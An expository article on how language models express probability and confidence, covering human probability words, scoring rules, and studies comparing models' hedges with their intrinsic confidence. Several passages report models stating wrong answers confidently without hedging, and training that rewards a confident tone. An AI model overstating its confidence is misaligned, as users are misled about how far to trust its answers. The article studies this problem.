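# Three-valued uncertainty in language model outputs, and how to train finer gradations

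## Three-level uncertainty in people, and what it would mean for a model

Language models often have to answer questions whose answers are uncertain. They can express that uncertainty with a probability word, such as "unlikely" or "almost certain", or with a number, such as 70%. Three-valued uncertainty is the habit of treating this whole range as only three values: the thing won't happen, it may, or it will. The idea, like much of the vocabulary for studying it in models, comes from the psychology of human judgement.

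### The remark about three settings

People usually credit the psychologist Amos Tversky with the idea that most people have only three settings for probability, "gonna happen," "not gonna happen," and "maybe". The wording comes from *Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. In a passage that appears in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*, Tetlock recalls Tversky making the remark offhand some thirty years earlier. The attribution therefore rests on Tetlock's memory, and the remark is an observation, not an experimental result.

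In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a series of seminars, Tetlock (2015) said that a story about Barack Obama had reminded him of Tversky's claim. In his telling, Obama's advisers estimated in early 2011 the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ranged from about 35% to 95%, with a median of about 75%, and Obama replied that it seemed like a coin flip. Tetlock then asked his audience to imagine friends giving Obama the same range of estimates for a basketball game between Duke and Ohio State. He expected that Obama would have called it three to one for Duke. This thought experiment doesn't prove anything about Obama, but it illustrates the difference between the levels of uncertainty a person can tell apart and the levels he thinks are proper to use. Tetlock also made a milder claim than Tversky's, saying that people sometimes act as though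 there were three levels and sometimes as though there were five or seven.

Survey data only partly fit the remark. In *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations in the health and retirement study*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) examined how people rated probabilities from 0 to 100 in a large American survey between 2002 and 2014. The answers cluster at multiples of 5 and 10, and 25 and 75 are more common than other numbers ending in 5. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the centre, while about 5% did the reverse. The coarse centre looks like Tversky's "maybe", but the ends do not look like single settings, because many people who round heavily in the middle still make small distinctions near 0 and 100.

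### How far readings of probability words differ

The words people use for uncertainty don't show how many levels they distinguish, because two people can attach one word to very different probabilities. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, ran into this problem in 1951 and gave the classic account of it in *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964). An intelligence estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind, Kent said about 65:35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

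Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but gave that up because the evidence could not support such fine steps and readers would not infer them from the words. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five levels between impossibility and certainty. "Almost certain" stood for about 93%, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. "Almost certainly not" stops at 12% and "probably not" starts at 20%, so no phrase covers a 15% chance. They reserved an unmodified "possible" for cases in which the analyst could give no odds at all.

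Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that he was giving language a false precision. He conceded their point that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully a writer chose the word. He gave up the idea of printing the chart in every estimate, although American intelligence agencies later adopted similar scales.

The disagreement is not uniform across words. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a CIA survey from the same period, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents and much disagreement elsewhere. The ranges in Tetlock (2016), in *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious About Keeping Score?*, a set of slides, show a similar pattern:

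| Phrase | Range of probabilities |
|---|---|
| it's a possibility | 0.1% to 45% |
| it could happen | 2% to 56% |
| some chance | 5% to 42% |
| it might happen | 9% to 64% |
| risky | 11% to 83% |
| distinct possibility | 21% to 84% |
| it's a real possibility | 22% to 89% |
| maybe | 31% to 69% |
| it's probable | 55% to 90% |
| slam dunk, or sure thing | 95% to 100% |

A probability of 40% falls inside eight of these ten ranges. The exact endpoints are not very reliable. In his 2015 seminar, Tetlock put "could" and "might" at roughly 10% to 85%, and *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a text from the forecasting company Good Judgment, gives "maybe" the range that the slides give "a real possibility", 22% to 89%. The ranges are wide in all of these sources.

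Writers on the subject most often cite the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles in April 1961. Early that year the Joint Chiefs of Staff evaluated the CIA's plan and wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports, based on a 1979 history, that the Chiefs had privately agreed on about 30%. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the evaluation, had expected readers to take "a fair chance" as "not too good", but President Kennedy took it as favourable.

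The story is good evidence that one phrase carried two meanings, but weaker evidence that the phrase led to the invasion. The 1979 history draws on Gray's recollections from long after the failure, and *Superforecasting* gives a slightly different figure, odds of 3 to 1 against. The memorandum also gave Kennedy another reason for optimism, a "favorable assessment" of the chance of initial military success. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* shows that the Chiefs were judging an earlier version of the plan, which called for a landing at Trinidad.

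### Fifty per cent as "I don't know"

Numbers remove much of this ambiguity, but an answer of 50% can still be ambiguous. When surveys ask people for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, implausibly many answer 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found that this "blip" disappeared when respondents got an explicit response scale instead of an open question. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, attributed it to the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to say that they don't know, so they can answer 50 without having judged the chances to be even.

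One remedy is to ask people what they meant. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) had 1,020 people estimate their chances of living or dying over the next ten years and then say whether each figure was a good estimate or whether they did not know. The same confusion arises, more strongly, when probabilities are expressed in words. In an experiment with 1,202 people, reported in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) found that the fifty-fifty blip was weaker when probabilities were given as numbers. A cluster in the middle of a model's answers would be ambiguous in the same way, since it could reflect a judgement that the chances are even or no estimate at all. Kent wanted to preserve this distinction when he separated "possible" from "chances about even".

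### What "collapse" could mean for a model

Someone who says that a language model collapses uncertainty into three levels could be making any of three claims.

1. The model knows only a few levels. Its training has taught it to separate what is almost certain from what is doubtful and nothing finer, so no way of asking would extract more.
2. The model knows many levels and uses few. This is Obama as Tetlock imagined him, able to say "three to one" about basketball and saying "50-50" about bin Laden.
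3. The model uses many words that do not differ in the confidence behind them. Its answers contain "probably", "I think" and "it's possible", and look finely graded, but the answers under each label are equally likely to be right.

To tell these apart, researchers need a measure of confidence that does not depend on what the model reports about itself. They usually use intrinsic confidence, which they estimate by asking the model the same question many times. If 14 of 20 samples agree with an answer, intrinsic confidence in it is 70%. If this measure varies smoothly from 30% to 100% across a set of questions while the stated confidence is always 90% or 95%, the model has finer distinctions than it reports, and the fault is in the reporting. If the measure itself falls into two or three clumps, the model may have little more to report. Neither comparison depends on the model's vocabulary.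 Counting its different hedges (words or phrases that mark an answer as less than certain) would make a model with the third fault look the most careful.

Good evidence supports the second claim over the first, at least in people. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding numerical forecasts to a few levels made them less accurate.

### Events and answers

Tversky's remark was about whether things will happen, but most studies of language models measure the model's confidence that its own answer is right, largely because questions with known answers are easy to mark. Kent's essay opens with an example of both kinds of uncertainty. An officer describing aerial photographs says an airfield is "almost certainly" military, which he could in principle check. He adds that the other country will "probably" extend the runways, which that country may not yet have decided. *Epistemic versus Aleatory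 Judgment Under Uncertainty* illustrates the distinction with a bingo player, who does not know whether her number will come up, and a juror, who does not know whether the defendant is guilty.

A model can be completely sure of its answer about an event that is itself uncertain. When asked for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, it should say 50% and be sure that this is right. Twenty samples would all give the same answer, so the usual estimate of intrinsic confidence would be 100%, even though the event is as uncertain as possible. Sample agreement therefore measures confidence in an answer and provides little information about the chance of an event. A model could also grade its confidence in quiz answers finely and still give every election a 50% chance, so results on one kind of uncertainty should be applied to the other with some caution.

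### Measures

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims are true. About 70% of the claims it puts at 70% should be true, and if only 50% are, the gap is 20 points. Expected calibration error, a common summary measure, is the average gap across groups of claims with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size.

Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates claims that prove true from claims that prove false. A model that gives 80% to every answer and gets 80% of them right has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Tetlock described a less extreme case, a forecaster who says only 60% or 40%, where the forecasted events happen at those rates. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but listeners get only "minor shades of 'maybe'". Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received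 higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Granularity is how many levels of confidence a speaker distinguishes. Friedman and colleagues count these levels in bins. Whole percentages from 0 to 100 make 101 bins, and "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence make three. Good calibration can hide poor granularity. If half of the events that someone calls 50% have a 20% chance and the other half 80%, about half of them will happen, and the person will look perfectly calibrated.

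Faithfulness is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is right. A correct answer that includes "certainly" is still unfaithful if only 14 of 20 samples agree.

The Brier score puts calibration and discrimination into one number. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. (Tetlock's slides add up the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles every score.) If the true chance is q, the expected score is

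q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The speaker can't change the term q(1 − q), and the other term is smallest when p equals q. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the speaker's true belief gives the best expected score. If the true chance is 70%, saying 70% scores 0.21 on average. A speaker with only three settings must choose between "maybe", which at 50% scores 0.25, and "gonna happen", which at 100% scores 0.30.

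The log score is also proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. It differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. A wrong forecast of 99% scores 4.6 and a wrong 100% scores infinity, whereas the Brier score in this form cannot exceed 1. Tetlock likened rules that give a wrong 100% an infinite penalty to capital punishment.

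Honesty is the best strategy under these rules only if the speaker's goal is a good score. When Tetlock explained the rules at the seminar, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that someone who says 100% and is right becomes "the go-to person". Kahneman agreed that someone who is 95% sure might do best to say 100%.

### How developers build a chat model

The stages of a chat model's training reward different things. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast body of text. Its loss is the log score for the token that actually comes next, so pretraining rewards accurate probabilities about text, not about whether a claim is true. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of requests with good replies, and the model picks up the manner of those replies, including their hedges. In preference training, people or other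 models judge which of two answers is better. Developers often train a reward model to predict these judgements, then train the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Such a reward is not necessarily a proper scoring rule, and if judges like a confident tone, the training will favour one. Many developers add reinforcement learning on checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that must pass tests. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether its stated confidence is 51% or 99%.

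## What models take probability words to mean

If a language model distinguished only three levels of likelihood, it should assign about the same percentage to "very unlikely", "unlikely" and "improbable", and a higher percentage, again about the same for each, to "probable", "likely" and "almost certain". Researchers can check this by asking models to turn such words into percentages, as psychologists have long asked people to do.

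### Eleven words and nineteen models

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models on eleven expressions. The models ranged from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The expressions were "almost certain", "even chance", "possible" and four pairs of opposites: "likely" and "unlikely", "probable" and "improbable", "very likely" and "very unlikely", and "certain" and "impossible". For each one, the model gave the probability that an event described that way would happen, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The researchers explained what 0, 50 and 100 meant because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. Each model answered ten times per expression. In a second version of the test, it also had to explain its number in a few sentences.

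The human averages used for comparison come from Mosteller and Youtz (1990), *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, which covers 52 expressions and 20 studies, mainly of students, medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly from study to study. The exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people.

The models put the words in the same order as people do. They agreed almost perfectly with each other, and closely with people, on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was at "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. "Possible" is the closest word on the list to Tversky's "maybe", and it also has the least settled meaning. Some people read it as close to zero and others as close to fifty. Several of the stronger models may have a similar split, because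 when they had to explain their numbers, their answers for "possible" spread out while their answers for nearly every other word stayed fixed. Ten answers per word are too few to show whether the models' answers really form two clusters.

Apart from the three fixed points, the models gave most words higher probabilities than people did. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' averages add up to about 96, so the models placed these two words about 5 points higher on average. The shift was under 4 points per word for "probable" and "improbable", and under 2 for "very likely" and "very unlikely". The shift appeared about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but this difference was only marginally significant, and it was no longer significant when models explained their answers.

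### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues also ran a round-trip test to see how many levels a model can express when it chooses the words itself, which putting eleven words in order doesn't show. They drew a random number between 0 and 100 and asked the model for a word or short phrase that described this probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked what number it stood for. If a model turns 40 into "somewhat unlikely" and then reads that phrase as 35, the error is 5 points.

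Even a perfectly consistent speaker makes some error if he has only a few levels. Suppose he divides the scale into k equal bands and always reports the midpoint of the band. Each band is 100/k points wide, and a number drawn at random from a band lies, on average, a quarter of the band's width from its midpoint. The average error is therefore

(100/k) × 1/4 = 25/k.

If the numbers to be expressed are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a speaker who always says 50 is wrong by 25 points on average. A speaker with three levels can reduce the average error to 8.3 points at best, by placing them at about 17, 50 and 83. Someone who took Tversky's three settings literally, as 0, 50 and 100, would be wrong by 12.5 points on average.

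GPT-5.5 averaged 4.49, and 11 of the 19 models were under 8.3. The table gives the results for selected models, with the smallest number of levels the formula allows for each error.

| Model | Distinct numbers in its answers | Average error (points) | Fewest levels that allow this error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 4.49 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 4.63 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 5.02 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19 | 5.19 | 5 |
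| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 6.02 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 6.63 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 7.05 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23 | 8.27 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15 | 8.98 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 15.02 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 20.69 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10 | 26.77 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 27.01 | 1 |

Each model's 150 round trips started from only 30 draws, which produced 26 distinct numbers. With 30 draws, the average error of a perfect three-level speaker would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so GPT-OSS-20B's 8.27 is no evidence of a fourth level. For the same reason, the last column could be off by one even for the best models. But the errors of the five best models, between 4.49 and 6.02, are probably too far below the 8.3 expected of a three-level speaker to be explained by luck, so the vocabulary of the stronger models is not three-valued.

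The average error is a better guide than the count of distinct numbers, because a model that reads the same phrase as 60 on one occasion and 75 on another raises its count without conveying anything more. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest count, 23, but its error was middling. GPT-5.4 used only nine numbers but used them efficiently, and it chose nearly the same phrase every time it was given the same starting number.

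Four small models, GPT-5.4-nano, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen-14B, did worse than a speaker who always says 50. Petridis and colleagues tested whether each model's answers were related to the starting numbers by shuffling the answers among its questions 5,000 times and comparing the errors. Mistral-7B did no better than chance, and Llama3-8B was borderline. The four models' errors look like confusion about the task. They aren't a sign of three-valued uncertainty, because a speaker who used three levels consistently would have scored far better. When GPT-5.4-nano had to explain its reading of "impossible", it sometimes answered 50% for lack of context, and once it argued for 90%. Larger models seem to do better, since the error was 4.63 for the full GPT-5, 8.98 for GPT-5.4-mini and 26.77 for GPT-5.4-nano.

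The round trip tests only whether a model uses probability words consistently. A model could pass even if it consistently used the words to mean different probabilities than people do, so we need separate evidence that its meanings match theirs.

### Why other researchers find larger gaps

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, judged that agreement less favorably. They compared models with people on 17 expressions, in a 2024 preprint later published in *npj Complexity* (2026). In the preprint, GPT-3.5's readings differed significantly from people's for 11 expressions, and GPT-4's for 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance". The medians were identical for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". In a summary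 for general readers, *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI*, Kejriwal (2026) wrote that models "diverge sharply" from people on words like "maybe", although "maybe" is not among the preprint's 17 expressions.

These models are much older than most of those that Petridis and colleagues tested, but age is not the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 was closer to people than the more capable GPT-4 in most comparisons. In an earlier test, *Use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game*, Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and 50 people what 23 phrases would mean in medical or investment advice. GPT-4 agreed with the people at least as well as the typical person agreed with the others. It also spread the phrases more widely than people did, which is the opposite of what a collapse into "maybe" would produce. Where GPT-4 put two phrases 10 points apart, the human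 medians were only about 8 points apart.

The studies differ more in their prompts than in the models they tested. Petridis and colleagues presented each word on its own, while Tang and colleagues put the words in sentences about an event and asked how likely the event was. A typical prompt gave the statement "They will probably launch before us" and asked the model for its probability that they would launch first. The answer can therefore reflect the model's own estimate for the event as well as the meaning of "probably". When Tang and colleagues translated the prompts into Chinese, GPT-4's median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points.

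The studies also compared models with different groups of people. Tang and colleagues used a survey described on the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* page, whose 123 respondents came from its author's social media contacts. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) lists the survey's medians as 70 for "likely" and 20 for "unlikely". These add up to 90, whereas the averages from Mosteller and Youtz add up to 85. Measured against 90, the upward shift that Petridis and colleagues found for this pair would shrink from about 11 points in total to about 6, so about half of the models' apparent bias may come from the choice of benchmark.

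The two teams also used different standards for disagreement, so their findings conflict less than their conclusions. Tang and colleagues counted a word as divergent if a statistical test could distinguish the model's answers from people's, and a median difference of 5 points was enough for GPT-3.5's reading of "probable". The upward shift that Petridis and colleagues found was also statistically significant, so it would count as divergence by that standard. They nevertheless concluded that models track people closely, because the two curves have the same shape and mostly lie a few points apart.

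The upward shift is not general. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots what ten terms meant when they described medical risks. For "possible", the chatbots averaged 30%, while a meta-analysis of human studies gave 43%. Their individual readings ranged from about 14% for Grok 2.0 to 56% for Gemini 2.0. The chatbots also averaged well below people on "common" (36% against 59%) and "usual" (42% against 75%). Their averages for "unlikely", "probable", "likely" and "very likely" were within about 3 percentage points of people's. A more severe condition or an anxious tone in the question also changed most of the readings.

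Models agree with people fairly well on the probability words that people themselves agree on, but much less well on words such as "possible". None of these researchers found a model that reduced the whole vocabulary to three meanings.

### When the model has its own opinion

How a listener interprets a probability word should not depend on whether they agree with the speaker. If Maria thinks it "likely" that a certain city is the capital of Peru, a listener who knows she is wrong should still be able to say how sure she is. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether models can separate a speaker's certainty from their own view of the claim.

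The first experiment used statements that nobody could check, such as a claim that the speaker's boss has two pets. Each sentence had the form "[speaker] believes it is [expression] that [statement]", with one of 14 expressions. People and models estimated how probable the speaker thought the statement was, in multiples of 5 from 0 to 100. A model's answer scored the percentage of the 94 people's responses that matched it exactly. GPT-4 averaged 24.4 and Gemini 25.4, close to the highest possible score of 27.6. Individual people averaged 17.6, and seven of the ten models did significantly better.

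This comparison favors the models because people's answers vary around the most common one, so a model that always gives the most common answer will match more people than a typical person does. The result shows that these models knew the usual meaning of the words, but not that they understood them better than people do.

The next experiment used trivia and general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. The question was still about the speaker's belief, so the truth of the statement should not have mattered. But the six best models answered 7 points lower on average when the statement was false, a much larger difference than people showed. For "possible" the gap reached 49.5 points. In a follow-up with 400 science statements, nine of the ten models showed a significant gap, between about 6 and 17 points.

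As an example from ordinary use, Belem and colleagues also asked ChatGPT in June 2024 to write headlines for two short texts with the same structure. In one, scientists thought it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change. In the other, scientists thought it "probable" that early vaccination raises the chance of autism. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" humans are the primary driver in the first headline, and that a study suggests a "possible link" in the second. It expressed the same word with different levels of confidence, depending on its own prior about each claim.

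This helps to explain why "possible" causes so much trouble. The word says little about how probable a statement is, so a model can substitute its own estimate. This may also explain some of the divergence in the study by Tang and colleagues, which asked for the model's own estimate. All ten models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier. The newer results from Petridis and colleagues don't show whether the problem persists, because they come from testing words without a statement to judge.

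### Knowing a word and using it

In all these tests, a model either gives the meaning of a word or picks a word to fit a number it already has. In an ordinary answer, it has to judge the probability itself before choosing a word. Tang and colleagues came closer to testing this when they gave GPT-4 a list of 20 measurements, such as heights, and asked how likely it was that another specimen from the same population would fall in a certain range. For some questions, GPT-4 had to choose among five phrases, from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". If 12 of the 20 heights were below 99, the right phrase for another height being below 99 was "maybe".

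GPT-4 chose phrases better than chance, but it tended to keep the same phrase when the researchers changed the probability by moving the limits of the range. It therefore scored almost perfectly on a measure that only penalised changes in the wrong direction, and much worse on one that required a new phrase when the probability had changed enough to need one. This behaviour looks more like three-valued uncertainty than any result from the word-to-number tests. Some of the errors may have been arithmetic, since GPT-4 chose the right phrase somewhat more often when prompted to compute the probability first.

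Chatbots may also answer only in words unless they are told to give a number. When Jackson and colleagues asked, as a patient might, what a medical risk term meant, GPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of its replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%. The percentages in their comparison with people come from a second experiment, in which the instructions required a number.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected GPT-4o's hedged answers to science questions and calculated which probability for each hedge would best predict whether the answers were right. Their values run from exactly 0 for "likely" to exactly 1 for "absolutely certain", which suggests that some rest on few cases, so the individual figures deserve little weight. Even so, the gap for "very likely" is striking. GPT-4o read the phrase as 77% when Jackson and colleagues asked what it meant, but the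 value that best fitted its own use was about 36%, half the value for "I think".

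## What a model's hedges say about its confidence

When a model hedges an answer with "probably" or "I think", the hedge should reflect how sure the model is. Researchers test this by comparing a model's hedges with its intrinsic confidence. If a model had only three levels of confidence, its different hedges would all correspond to about the same middling level.

### Whether models hedge when they are unsure

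Models seldom hedge unprompted. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express doubt. Preference training is one likely reason models hedge so little, since reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores.

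Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, devised the usual measure of the problem. They defined the decisiveness of a claim as the probability that a reader would give it from the wording alone, and had another model, Gemini Ultra, estimate it. They estimated intrinsic confidence from 20 more answers to the same question. The faithfulness of a claim with decisiveness d and intrinsic confidence c is

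1 − |d − c|.

If the wording suggests 90% and the intrinsic confidence is 60%, the claim scores 0.7. A model that is usually sure could score well by never hedging, so Yona and colleagues averaged the scores within each of ten bands of intrinsic confidence and then averaged the bands. A model that never hedges has d = 1, so each of its claims scores c and its overall score is about 0.5.

The five GPT and Gemini models tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions. None hedged, even where their answers changed from sample to sample. When the models were prompted to hedge if unsure, the best score rose to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra, but decisiveness still had little to do with confidence. The models hedged some high-confidence answers and stated some low-confidence ones without hedging.

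*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the simple instruction that worked best on each dataset. *MetaFaith* also tested prompts that told a model it was good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave it examples of hedges. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works, these prompts raised four models' scores to between 0.63 and 0.75, compared with 0.51 to 0.60 for a plain instruction to hedge. Prompts that kept the hedges but left out the talk of self-awareness produced more than half of the improvement. Others, including Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, have tried training instead of prompting.

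A model can score 0.75 without varying its hedges at all. If it worded every claim at exactly 50%, it would miss its intrinsic confidence by 25 points on average over the ten bands, which gives that score. A speaker who sorted claims correctly into three levels, at 17%, 50% and 83%, would score about 0.92, and none of these results is close to that. The score also doesn't show whether a prompt made a model match its hedges to its confidence or only made it hedge more claims.

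Hedging also depends on things other than confidence. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different social roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models either expressed no uncertainty or expressed it in only one form, words or numbers. In strict hierarchies they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. Question difficulty can't explain the change, because the questions were the same.

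### The average confidence behind each hedge

Faithfulness scores depend on how people read the words. A model might use "perhaps" in its own way, but consistently enough that a listener who knew its habits could tell how sure it was. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this weaker requirement in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 11 datasets and 13 models, from the small Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro.

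1. The model answers each question in one to three sentences, under an instruction to hedge precisely and to use at most one hedge per sentence.
2. A second model picks out the hedge in each sentence and merges variants such as "possible" and "possibly". Sentences without a hedge form a group of their own.
3. The first model answers the question 20 more times, and a judge model decides whether each new answer is consistent with the original sentence. A consistent answer counts as 1, an unclear one as 0.5 and an inconsistent one as 0. The average is the intrinsic confidence in the sentence. With 13 consistent answers, two unclear and five inconsistent, it is 70%.
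4. For every hedge that the model used at least ten times on a dataset, Liu and Cohan average this confidence over the sentences that contain it.

If a model's confidence averages 80% when it writes "probably" and 50% when it writes "possibly", the two words indicate different levels of confidence, but they are interchangeable as signals of confidence if the average is 70% for both.

Liu and Cohan measured how far apart the hedges' averages are with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of those averages divided by their mean. If the mean is 80%, for example, a coefficient of 0.2 is a standard deviation of 16 points. The coefficient ranged from 0.08, for Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Pro, to 0.29, for Llama3.1-8B. They concluded that models are poor at separating their hedges by confidence. They added that confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0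 to 1 within a task, so the models did have differences to express.

The coefficient alone doesn't establish this. A model normally gives the answer it finds most probable, so "unlikely" and "little chance" seldom fit that answer. The University of Illinois survey includes eight phrases from "about even", which people read as 50%, to "almost certain", which they read as 95%. The coefficient of variation of those eight human readings is 0.19, and the average for the 13 models is 0.20. A speaker who used these phrases exactly as people understand them would therefore appear to distinguish levels of confidence about as poorly as the typical model.

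The figures for single hedges are more informative. The table gives average confidence, in per cent, for six hedges used by Qwen3-32B. The number after ± is the standard deviation across sentences with that hedge. The task in HaluEval is to judge whether a given answer contains a fabrication, and SciQ consists of science exam questions.

| Hedge | PopQA | HaluEval | SciQ | Mean of 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
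| probably | 66 ± 18 | 67 ± 24 | 96 ± 10 | 83 |
| likely | 63 ± 17 | 66 ± 17 | 96 ± 10 | 82 |
| presumably | 59 ± 16 | 55 ± 19 | 99 ± 4 | 80 |
| apparently | 56 ± 13 | 56 ± 21 | 93 ± 8 | 79 |
| might | 55 ± 17 | 46 ± 21 | 86 ± 10 | 72 |
| possibly | 50 ± 16 | 24 ± 17 | 86 ± 11 | 68 |

The first four words hardly differ, and "might" and "possibly" are lower. On 10 of the 11 datasets, each of the first four had a higher average than either of the last two. But the differences are small. "Probably" and "possibly" are 15 points apart on average, whereas people put "probable" at about 68% and "possibly" at 38%, according to figures that Duan and colleagues compiled from earlier studies.

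Plainer admissions of doubt go with even lower confidence. On PopQA, Qwen3-32B's average confidence was 35% when it said "uncertain". On the same questions, GPT-5's was 26% for "not completely sure", compared with 75% for "as far as I know" and 81% for "likely". A model with only one level of uncertainty wouldn't produce gaps this wide.

Liu and Cohan also drew smoothed curves of the averages for each model and dataset. The smaller models' curves tend to have one dominant peak, while the larger models' curves have several peaks of similar height, which suggests a few distinct bands of confidence. However, each hedge contributes only one point to a curve, so a few hedges can make a peak, and Liu and Cohan did not quantify the bands.

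To use these levels, a listener would also have to know how hard the question was. "Possibly" on a science question goes with more confidence (86%) than "probably" on a PopQA question (66%). Across the 13 models, a hedge's average confidence on one dataset predicted the confidence of new sentences from that dataset with an error of 8 to 16 points, and of sentences from other datasets with an error of 12 to 29 points.

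### Hedging and not hedging

At first, the order of a model's hedges looks much more stable across datasets than their confidence values. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's hedges by average confidence on every dataset, counting unhedged sentences as one more item, and compared the rankings. They used a correlation that is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Ten of the 13 models scored 0.69 or more.

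Much of this agreement disappears when the unhedged sentences are left out:

| Model | Rank agreement with unhedged sentences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Agreement fell for 11 of the 13 models, all except those in the last two rows. So for most models, the most dependable distinction is between hedging and not hedging, and the order within the hedged part is weak.

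A single fixed item can have a surprisingly large effect on a rank correlation. Suppose that a model has n hedges whose order is random from one dataset to the next, and that unhedged sentences always come out on top. The expected correlation between two datasets is then

3/(n + 2),

which is 0.6 for three hedges and 0.25 for ten. A model with few hedges can therefore seem to have a fairly stable ranking when all it does reliably is state its surest answers flatly.

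Despite the effect on the ranking, removing the unhedged sentences barely changed the coefficient of variation for most models, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.16 to 0.25. If there were a wide gap between hedged and unhedged sentences, the remaining averages would have been closer together. Hedged sentences sometimes even average higher than unhedged ones. On SciQ, GPT-5's unhedged sentences averaged 74% and its "most likely" sentences averaged 81%.

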